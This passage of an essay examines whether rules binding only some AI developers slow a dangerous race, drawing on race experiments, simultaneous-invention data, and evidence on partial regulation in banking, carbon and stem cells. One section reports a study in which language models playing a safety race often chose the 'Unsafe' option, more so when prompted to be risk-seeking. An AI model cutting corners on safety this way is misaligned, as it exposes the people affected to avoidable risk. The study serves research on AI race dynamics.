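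Luck probably matters too. In an earlier patent race experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), progress was partly random, so a follower could hope for a breakthrough. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind. The race did not become one-sided as the gap widened, contrary to the theory the experiment tested. AI development presumably involves at least as much luck, so a rule that holds back one developer may discourage the others less than Kassab and Xie's results suggest.

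Kassab and Xie found that competition was fiercest when nobody was ahead, and that pairs who started level wasted more of the prize on investment than pairs who started apart. If a rule that binds only the leader used up the leader's advantage, it could therefore turn a lopsided race into a close one, with both sides spending heavily.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

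Each model's play also varied much less than that of the human players. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk far more strongly than people did, playing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues estimated how much each feature of the game helped predict a player's next move. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Two players can therefore look equally careful in a race without rules but respond differently if their opponent starts playing safe. A regulator that knows only how often a developer cuts corners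 today can't tell how that developer will react to a rule that binds only its competitors.

The instructions given to the AI models affected how they played more than anything in the game did. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive on a six-point scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Changing the description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, how careful they were would probably depend heavily on what the company told them.

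They also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't support the idea that each extra rival makes a race more reckless, but they are weak evidence against it, because each setting had only ten races and the payoffs changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the falling-behind account. GPT-5.4-nano's play barely changed with its position.

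It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among those above. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but a model's choices in this race are still poor evidence of what people running a company would do.

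### Agreements and broken promises

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about AI development, players can negotiate with, inspect and attack each other, which the players in these experiments couldn't do. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, choosing policies and research projects over several turns, some of them in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from 2020 to 2024.

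No team delayed deploying the most powerful kind of AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Companies that were close to the goal either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share its cost. Many players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain this.

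In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players can't do this in the laboratory races, but such attacks would matter if a rule slowed one country and not its rival.

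These observations are far less reliable than the experiments. The facilitators who wrote them up had also designed the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules encourage companies to race ahead unless governments act. Teams also have no reputation left to protect after the last turn, which may explain some of the recklessness at the end. However, a patent-race experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarise, provides some laboratory evidence of the same problem. Players could choose to invest jointly, and those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

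### A player who has to play safe

Suppose that a rule forced one player in Fernández Domingos and Han's race to choose Safe in every round, and that the free player knew this. The free player could then win by half a step with a single Unsafe round. The game's payoffs give these average earnings, in units, for three simple plans:

| Free player's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
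|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

At the two higher risk levels, a free player who faced a bound one and cared only about money would play Unsafe exactly once. With a 90% maximum risk, this would mean a 12% chance of an accident, compared with 90% for each of two free players who always played Unsafe. As in the basic race model, binding one side makes a self-interested rival more careful. However, the bound player would earn about 9 units instead of the 59 available if both played Safe.

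People may not calculate like this. They played Unsafe less often after an opponent's Safe move, so a bound player's visible caution might make the free player more cautious too. That depends on why people responded this way. Some may have been returning a favour. Others may have played Safe to avoid provoking the opponent, a motive that disappears against a bound player, who can't retaliate.

The closest experiment on one-sided restraint is about pollution. In *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004), one player decided on emission cuts before the others, who could see the decision. In the early rounds, most leaders cut emissions by nearly as much as would have been best for the group. Few followers did the same, and most took advantage of the leader's restraint. The leaders chose their cuts freely and nobody was racing, but the result gives reason to doubt that one actor's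 restraint is enough to persuade others to follow.

The other uncertainty is whether the bound player will obey the rule. If real developers behave like the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, bound developers will be most tempted to break the rule when they see an unbound rival cutting corners, even if they have not yet fallen far behind. Inspectors would then need to watch bound firms most closely when unbound ones become more reckless.

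A direct test would be cheap, since participants in the original experiment could earn at most £7 each. Researchers could remove the Unsafe option for one player in every pair and tell only half of the opponents about it. If the informed opponents took more risks than the uninformed ones, the difference would show how much of people's restraint depends on the possibility of retaliation.

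## The record of simultaneous invention

If a rule stops one developer, the technology still arrives when the next one finishes, so the rule could delay it by as long as the stopped developer's lead, whether that is two months or ten years. Researchers choose the size of this lead in models and experiments, but counts of simultaneous invention give some idea of how close real competitors tend to be.

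### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, by Newton and Leibniz. The list had 148 cases, according to the management scholar Michaël Bikard, writing for INSEAD Knowledge. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein.

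Merton concluded that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those with only one author. One piece of evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, which other scientists later made again. Another, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, was scientists' concern for priority, which suggests they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. The claim is hard to refute, because a discovery with one known author can always count as one that others would have made if they hadn't read about it first.

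The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar argument about patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He added that the true exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. His exceptions include penicillin and the photocopier, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2011).

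Critics dispute whether the inventors on such lists made the same thing. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), argued that Lemley got his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Lemley rejected their account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) argues more generally that he treats simultaneous inventions as interchangeable when they were not.

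This objection is stronger in patent law than in the regulation of dangerous technologies. A small difference between two inventions can decide a patent case, but it matters to a safety regulator only if it makes the rival's version less harmful. For example, pathogens from two laboratories could start the same kind of pandemic even if their genetic sequences differed.

A bigger problem is that the lists include only cases of simultaneous discovery. As the economics writer Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list of examples shows that simultaneous discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Measuring that also requires counting the discoveries that no one else made independently.

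### How often it happens

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, used an algorithm to find simultaneous discoveries instead of relying on famous examples. It looks for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cite inside the same brackets, as they tend to do when two papers report the same finding. The algorithm found 10,927 pairs. Many had appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way editors acknowledge a shared discovery.

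The method is better at finding pairs than at estimating how common they are. It counts a pair only if both papers have at least five citations, so it misses cases where the second team gave up or its paper drew little notice. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by studying structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually for two to six months. If a second team uploads the same structure during that time, it must have finished without seeing the first team's result.

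Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of all projects. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of a protein complex on 27 March 2013. A team in Leiden, which had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team, uploaded nearly the same structure a week later.

Clancy gathered several other estimates, which are also low:

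| Field | Sign of a second discoverer | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 1966 | Academics reported that someone had beaten them to their current project | About 2.5% of projects |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Two teams uploaded the same structure before either could see the other's | 5% of projects |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Separate papers introduced the same technical word in the same year | Up to 5.6% of new words |
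| American patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office had to decide who invented something first | About 0.02% of patents |

These figures are much lower than Lemley's "almost all", partly because they are based on a narrower definition of simultaneous. A team that would have finished a year after its rival does not count as a racer in Hill and Stein's main sample, but its work might well appear on a list of near-simultaneous inventions.

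The other reason is that most papers and patents are unimportant, and important problems attract more people. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists knew before they started work on it. Races occurred for more than 10% of the most promising structures and less than 6% of the least promising.

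Clancy used rates like these to calculate the chance that someone else would eventually make a discovery if its first author dropped it. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. At 10% per year, which Clancy considers possible for an important idea, that falls to 12%.

### Why inventions coincide

According to the oldest explanation, described by Merton (1963) in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, some discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Merton noted that this idea had itself been rediscovered repeatedly, including by Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

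Chance can also produce coincidences if there are enough searchers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed models in which many people each have a small probability of finding a given idea. The number who find it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events. If the average number of finders is µ, the probability that exactly k people find the idea is

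P(k) = e^(−µ) × µ^k / k!

If an average of one person finds each idea, 37% of ideas are found by nobody, 37% by one person, and 26% by two or more. Historians can only see the ideas that somebody found, so they would see two or more finders in 42% of cases. Simultaneous discovery would look common even though no discovery was inevitable and more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made.

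Researchers also read the same journals, so one published result can lead many of them to pursue the next one at the same time, as the discovery of nuclear fission did in 1939. Research diverged when scientists could not read each other's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. Citations of papers from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had largely neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions.

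Isolated groups can still make the same discovery. British government mathematicians, for example, found public-key cryptography in secret a few years before American academics did. But the wartime evidence suggests that competitors are often close behind partly because they can read the leader's work. A rule that also stops the leader from publishing might therefore delay competitors by more than the leader's original lead. The protein races provide some support for this, since teams that had not finished when a rival published were more likely than other losing teams to build on the winning structure.

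### How much delay a rule can buy

Suppose five teams work independently, and each has a constant chance of success that gives it an average wait of ten years. Economists call such a race memoryless, because a team's past effort doesn't bring it closer to success. The teams' chances add up, so the average wait for the first success is ten years divided by the number of teams, or two years with all five.

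Now suppose instead that all five teams depend on the same prerequisites and follow one another at fixed distances. The first will finish in two years and the others at six-month intervals after it. The table shows when the technology arrives if a rule stops some of the teams, starting with the leader:

| Teams stopped | Average wait, independent teams | Wait, teams at fixed distances |
|---|---|---|
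| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 10 years | 4 years |

Stopping one team delays the invention by six months in both cases. Stopping four delays it by eight years if the teams are independent, but by only two if they follow one another at fixed distances. Which four the rule stops matters only in the second case, where stopping the last four causes no delay and holding the leader back for three years causes no more delay than holding it back for six months.

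Most rules slow developers instead of stopping them. If a rule halves the chances of four of the five independent teams, the average wait rises from 2 years to 3.3, and the fifth team's chance of being first rises from 20% to 33%. If the rule stops those four teams and the fifth doubles its effort in response, the average wait is 5 years, compared with 10 if the fifth team's effort stays the same.

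The two cases can also overlap. If nobody can succeed until a shared prerequisite arrives after eight years, and each team then needs one more year on average, the first of five independent teams will succeed after about 8.2 years, while a single team would take about nine. Stopping four of the five therefore delays the first success by less than ten months, unless those four were building the prerequisite.

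### Which case the record supports

In the memoryless race with five teams, the second success comes 2.5 years after the first on average, and within one year only a third of the time. If near-ties are as common among major inventions as Lemley believes, five slow and independent teams can't explain them. A hundred such teams could, since the first two successes would be about five weeks apart. But the first success would also come about five weeks after the search began, so the date of the invention would depend almost entirely on when the search became possible. If near-ties are common, for whatever reason, stopping the leader would gain very little time.

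The record therefore suggests that when a technology's importance is obvious in advance, several teams are waiting for the same prerequisites. Stopping the leader then delays the technology by roughly its lead over the next team, which among leading AI companies would usually be a few months. However, Hill and Stein found that the outcome of a protein race was hard to predict and that low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones, so a regulator who restricts only the apparent leader may not be restricting the team that would have finished first.

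This conclusion is tentative, because it relies partly on lists of famous cases. Even among the most promising proteins, only about one structure in ten involved a late-stage race. Work on obscure ideas is more like a memoryless race with very few teams, and if there is only one team, stopping it could delay a discovery for decades. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Regulators seldom benefit from this fragility, since they are unlikely to restrict a technology before anyone sees why it matters, and a restriction may draw attention to the idea.

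### What being second costs

Developers race harder when they expect to lose more by coming second. In structural biology, Hill and Stein found a much smaller penalty than the total loss assumed in many race models. The losing team's paper was only 2.6% less likely to be published, though it was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the two papers' total.

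Five years after losing a race, scientists were about 6% less likely to be contributing to the protein database, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. Reputation also affected how citations were divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the laboratory it beat.

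Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected losing a race to be far worse than it was. They guessed that a losing paper would receive 59% fewer citations, and they put the chance of losing between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the data.

The basic race model gives a rough idea of how much this mistake could matter. If citations measured everything the teams cared about, a 21% penalty would correspond to an enmity of 0.21. At that level, two evenly matched teams that know nothing about their capabilities would take complete care. At the 59% penalty that scientists imagined, the same teams would choose a care level of 0.85 and accept a 15% risk of disaster. Correcting beliefs about second place might therefore make a race safer without any binding rules. Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty itself by still considering papers for a limited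 time after a rival publishes first. The penalty for losing is probably larger in commercial or military races.

### Speed and care

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the same database to examine whether competition makes scientists careless. The database records objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment could resolve. They compared promising structures, near the top of the range of predicted citations, with those near the bottom. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

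Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map many different proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should fall just as steeply for them.

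Quality fell much less steeply with a protein's promise in the structural-genomics groups, which spent slightly longer on promising proteins. Hill and Stein estimated from this difference that competition made other scientists finish promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This may be an underestimate, since the structural-genomics groups probably cared somewhat about being first.

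A survey experiment gave similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival team was either likely or unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, though people may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks. A larger survey covering other sciences found similar effects in most fields.

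Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Haste does more harm when a technology's accidents are irreversible, because a second team can redo a poor protein structure but cannot recall an escaped virus.

The structural-genomics groups are also a rough example of what happens when only some researchers are free from the pressure to be first. They stayed more careful on promising proteins while other scientists kept racing. However, only 3% of their structures were in races, compared with 8% of other scientists', so they seldom had to stay careful while competing with a rival. They also had public funding that didn't depend on winning. A company that has to follow a safety rule while competing for customers and investors would find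 it harder to be as careful.

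## Measured effects of rules that cover only part of an industry

The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's data raced without any safety rule. In banking, electricity and heavy industry, governments have regulated some competitors and exempted others for years at a time, and economists have measured or simulated the effects on both groups. Few of these rules concerned new technologies, but the studies estimate how much of a rule's effect exempt competitors undo and whether regulated ones fall behind.

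### British banks and foreign branches

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The minimums applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches, whose home regulators typically required 8%. Lenders competing for the same customers in the same city therefore had different rules.

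Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 banks bound by a regulator's minimum capital requirements and 173 branches that were not. They found that raising a bank's requirement by one percentage point reduced its lending growth by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. A regulator may tighten the rules for a bank whose loans are going bad, and such a bank would lend less anyway. The researchers argue that this is unlikely here, because the regulator mostly examined banks' management and reporting systems, and its changes to the requirements did not track past or future loan losses.

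They then compared each branch with the bound banks that lent to the same sectors of the economy. When stricter minimums cut those banks' lending growth by 1 percentage point, the branch's lending growth rose by about 3 points. Leakage was much less than 300%, though, because the average bound bank had £9.5 billion of lending and the average branch only £630 million. Adjusting for the size and number of lenders gives

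3 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

or leakage of about one third. If bound banks cut their lending by £90 million, the branches lend £30 million more, and total lending falls by £60 million.

Aiyar and colleagues consider this estimate a lower bound, since companies can also borrow from abroad or sell bonds. Their preliminary work suggests that foreign groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other, and that this leakage was larger than leakage between unrelated lenders. Similarly, a developer with laboratories in two countries might be able to move a project between them more easily than a competitor could copy it.

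The extra lending came from the branches, whose minimum capital requirements were about three percentage points lower on average. Banks bound by the rule did not detectably pick up business from each other. The loans that moved to the branches therefore probably had less capital behind them, so the rule may have lost more than a third of its effect on the safety of the banking system.

### Which producers a rule binds

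The effect of a partial rule also depends on which actors it covers. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, modelled an industry in which a few large firms sell the same product and some of them must buy a permit for every tonne they emit. Permits raise the bound firms' costs, so the exempt firms gain sales. The exempt firms' extra emissions are

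L = τ × N₁ × N₀ × e₁ × e₀ / [(N + 1) × b]

where τ is the price of a permit, N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of bound and exempt firms, N is their total, and e₁ and e₀ are the two groups' average emissions per unit of output. The last term, b, is how steeply the price rises when the industry produces less. Leakage is therefore higher when customers are sensitive to price. It is also higher when the industry is more competitive, because a small difference in costs then moves more sales.

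A small example shows how much the choice of firm matters. Suppose that there are two firms, a dirty one that emits 3 tonnes per unit of output and a clean one that emits 1. With the permit price scaled to give round numbers, the model gives these changes in emissions:

| Firms bound | Dirty firm | Clean firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −15 tonnes | +1 tonne | −14 tonnes |
| Dirty firm only | −18 tonnes | +3 tonnes | −15 tonnes |
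| Clean firm only | +3 tonnes | −2 tonnes | +1 tonne |

Regulating only the dirty firm works slightly better than regulating both, because making the clean firm buy permits shifts some of its sales back to the dirty one. Regulating only the clean firm increases total emissions, with leakage of 150%. With two firms, both effects occur whenever the dirty firm emits more than twice as much per unit as the clean one.

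Fowlie gives another reason why partial coverage can be better for society than full coverage. Large firms with little competition already produce less than would be best for their customers, and a rule that covers every firm reduces output further. Exempting some firms limits that loss, and if the exempt firms have lower production costs, it also shifts production to them.

For a dangerous technology, this supports binding the most careless developers first. Voluntary pledges tend to bind the most careful first, and national laws may too if those developers are in the countries most willing to regulate. But the example depends on the dirty firm losing sales to the clean one. If an exempt developer would proceed at the same speed whatever its rivals' costs, binding the careful developer would do less harm.

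### A simulation of Californian electricity

Fowlie applied a more detailed version of the model to electricity in the western United States, using data on individual power plants and hourly demand in 2004. The simulation compared two schemes with a permit price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. One covered every producer in the region, and the other covered only California producers, which could lose sales to plants in neighbouring states.

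Regulating every plant reduced emissions by 8.5%, while regulating only Californian plants achieved 35% of that reduction. Leakage explains only part of the gap, because plants outside California also had no reason to cut their own emissions. Each ton of reduction cost $78 under the partial scheme and $31 under the full one, because the partial scheme left cheap reductions in other states unused and moved some production to less efficient plants.

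With perfect competition, the partial scheme achieved 25% of the full reduction, and the cost rose from under $6 to $80 per ton. The version in which large producers held back output to raise prices matched actual 2004 prices better, so its 35% figure is probably more realistic. Both figures are short-run, since the simulation let companies switch between existing plants but not build new ones.

California was then planning to charge whoever first delivered imported power in the state for the emissions from producing it. The state would thus use access to its market to influence producers outside its jurisdiction. Fowlie expected the charge to reduce leakage but not eliminate it, because tracing imported power to a particular plant is difficult.

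### Carbon leakage in models and in practice

Most research on leakage concerns emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. Branger and Quirion collected 310 modelled estimates from 25 studies and found that leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The latest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found a range from −8% to 90% and a mean of 27%. Negative leakage means that emissions outside the scheme fell too, for example because cleaner methods spread.

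Some of the modelled leakage occurs through fuel prices, without any factory moving or customer switching supplier. When bound countries burn less fuel, its world price falls and other countries burn more. In *Border carbon adjustments*, Quirion (2019) uses this to explain why some leakage remains even if importers have to pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Such charges reduced the leakage estimates by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Something similar could happen in AI development if a rule made bound developers buy fewer chips or hire fewer researchers, since both would become cheaper for everyone else.

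Wider coverage reduces leakage. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, estimated leakage fell by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. The reduction also depends on which countries join. In one of those models, leakage through lost sales fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort, because China has a large market and many energy-intensive factories.

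Studies of companies' actual behavior have found less leakage through trade in goods. Chen and colleagues combined 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors between 2000 and 2020, estimates median leakage at about 3% and mean leakage at 14%. The mean is higher because leakage was much higher in some cases, notably in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. An average can therefore be a poor guide to leakage under a rule that covers one small country or one industry that is unusually easy to move.

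In *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues studied manufacturers covered by the EU's emissions trading scheme. The scheme reduced these firms' emissions by 14–16%, and there was no sign that they outsourced polluting production to firms outside it. Instead, they invested in ways to produce the same goods with fewer emissions.

These reassuring results come mostly from a period when the rule was lenient. European governments gave many free permits to the industries most exposed to foreign competition, so those industries had little reason to leave. The evidence on investment is also more worrying than the evidence on trade. Across four studies, Chen and colleagues found that trading schemes significantly increased investment outside the areas they covered. However, some of these studies counted new subsidiaries, and that count does not measure how much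 pollution moved with them.

Companies in China's regional pilot schemes also shifted emissions to sister companies outside the schemes, even though permits cost only about $5 per ton. But companies covered by the schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at sites the schemes didn't cover as well, perhaps because they used the same energy-saving methods everywhere.

### American stem cell research after 2001

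None of these studies shows whether a partial rule holds back scientific discovery. The best evidence on this question comes from American limits on research with human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Isolating them destroyed embryos, which many people opposed on moral grounds.

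In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing embryonic stem cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. Many of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which limited their medical use. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Rules varied in other countries, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field.

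Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting the papers that cited 16 important early articles on stem cells. They compared the American share of these papers with the American share of papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, because the American share of most sciences was falling as other countries invested more. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but no new rule applied to RNA interference. If the American share fell further in stem cell research, the policy was the likely cause.

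American output was 35–40% below the level this comparison predicted. The gap narrowed from an average of 59% in 2002 and 2003 to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the difference between American and foreign output was no longer statistically detectable.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised funds, but the first grants did not arrive until December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

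Working with foreign colleagues also helped American scientists keep up. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell further behind. The policy therefore pushed some American scientists to work with colleagues in countries with looser rules. Regulators who want to slow a line of research would count this as evasion, although it also helped scientists bound by the policy stay close to the most advanced work in their field.

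The funding limits may not explain the whole shortfall. Output was already about half the expected level in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to have had much effect on published papers. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election may have discouraged scientists. The method also measures American work relative to foreign work, so a surge abroad would look much like a decline at home. And it counts only research that built on the early articles, so it would miss scientists who responded by inventing a different way to make such cells.

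### Whether strict rules make firms more inventive

Firms bound by a strict rule might even benefit from it. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), the economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings could sometimes exceed the cost of complying. This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, needs separate evidence that rules cause more innovation and that the innovation leaves firms better off overall.

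In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies in the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar companies outside it. The scheme increased covered companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. But it covered only a small share of the companies that patent such technology, so Europe's total low-carbon patenting rose by less than 1%.

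Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found less encouraging results in an earlier study of American industries, *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997). Industries with higher compliance costs later spent more on research, but there was little evidence that they produced more patents. The extra spending may have gone into meeting the rules.

Evidence that firms end up better off is weaker. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer and colleagues found no detectable contraction in value added, employment or investment among the companies they studied. The companies did not fall behind, but Porter and van der Linde had hoped for more, and the free permits had kept the cost of the rule low.

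Even a strong version of the hypothesis would give a developer covered by a rule only limited reassurance about winning a race. The European companies became more inventive at cutting emissions, which the rule rewarded. By the same logic, a safety rule would probably make developers better at safety. That would help them win only if customers paid for safer products or the same research also improved performance. The world as a whole might still benefit if developers not covered by the rule adopted the resulting methods without taking greater risks elsewhere in response.

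### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer match to software regulation. It limits how companies may collect and use personal data. Like the AI Act, it applies to companies largely according to the market they serve, so its effects are better evidence of a rule's burden than of the disadvantage of being based in a regulated country.

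*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, European companies made fewer investment deals than the comparison predicted and raised less money in each. A likely reason is that a young European company usually depends on European customers, while an American one can start at home and deal with the GDPR later. But American companies with European users also had to comply, so the study does not cleanly compare regulated and unregulated companies.

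Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The law affected apps from all over the world, so they had no obvious group of exempt apps for comparison, and the estimate relies heavily on timing. It is also little help in judging how many of the missing apps would have been worth having, although they estimated, using a model in the same paper, that users lost a good deal.

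The law also affected competition among the companies it bound. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. Most of the change disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

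As with stem cells, the actors with the most resources coped best. A rule on AI developers may similarly push smaller companies out while barely changing the largest companies' positions relative to each other. This would leave fewer competitors, which usually makes a race safer in the basic model. It would also leave fewer companies in control of the technology, which a regulator might reasonably consider a harm in itself.

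### How closely these cases resemble a race

Banks and power plants compete for many small gains rather than one large prize, and each loan or tonne of carbon adds a little to the total harm. A rule with leakage of one third therefore keeps two thirds of its benefit. A low leakage rate is much less reassuring when the harm comes from a single invention, because an unbound developer that carries on exactly as before causes no leakage but can still finish the invention, in which case the rule has only delayed it.

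A large prize would also give developers outside the rules more reason to expand than the foreign branches had, but they may find it harder to expand quickly. A power plant with spare capacity can raise its output within hours, and a bank can lend more within months. A laboratory taking over a rival's work may need specialised equipment and experienced staff, which can take years to assemble. Leakage in technology development may therefore start more slowly than in power or banking but eventually grow larger.

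Stem cell research is the closest of these cases to a race, since scientists gain by publishing first. But the field offered many separate discoveries, so a laboratory that missed one could still pursue others. The length of a setback matters more when there is only one prize. If papers were a good measure of progress, American scientists would have lost about 14 months of work to a 59% shortfall over two years, but they had time to recover. With the same shortfall, an AI company would lose a lead of a few months well before the end of the first year, and a recovery in the third year could come too late.

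Most of these rules were also mild. They raised capital requirements by a few percentage points, put a modest price on carbon or closed off one source of research money. Their measured effects may not hold for a rule that forbids a line of development or greatly slows it. Moving a factory or a laboratory abroad has a large one-off cost, so a company may stay put under a series of small restrictions and then leave when one more makes the move worthwhile.

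## Nuclear weapons and the states outside the rules

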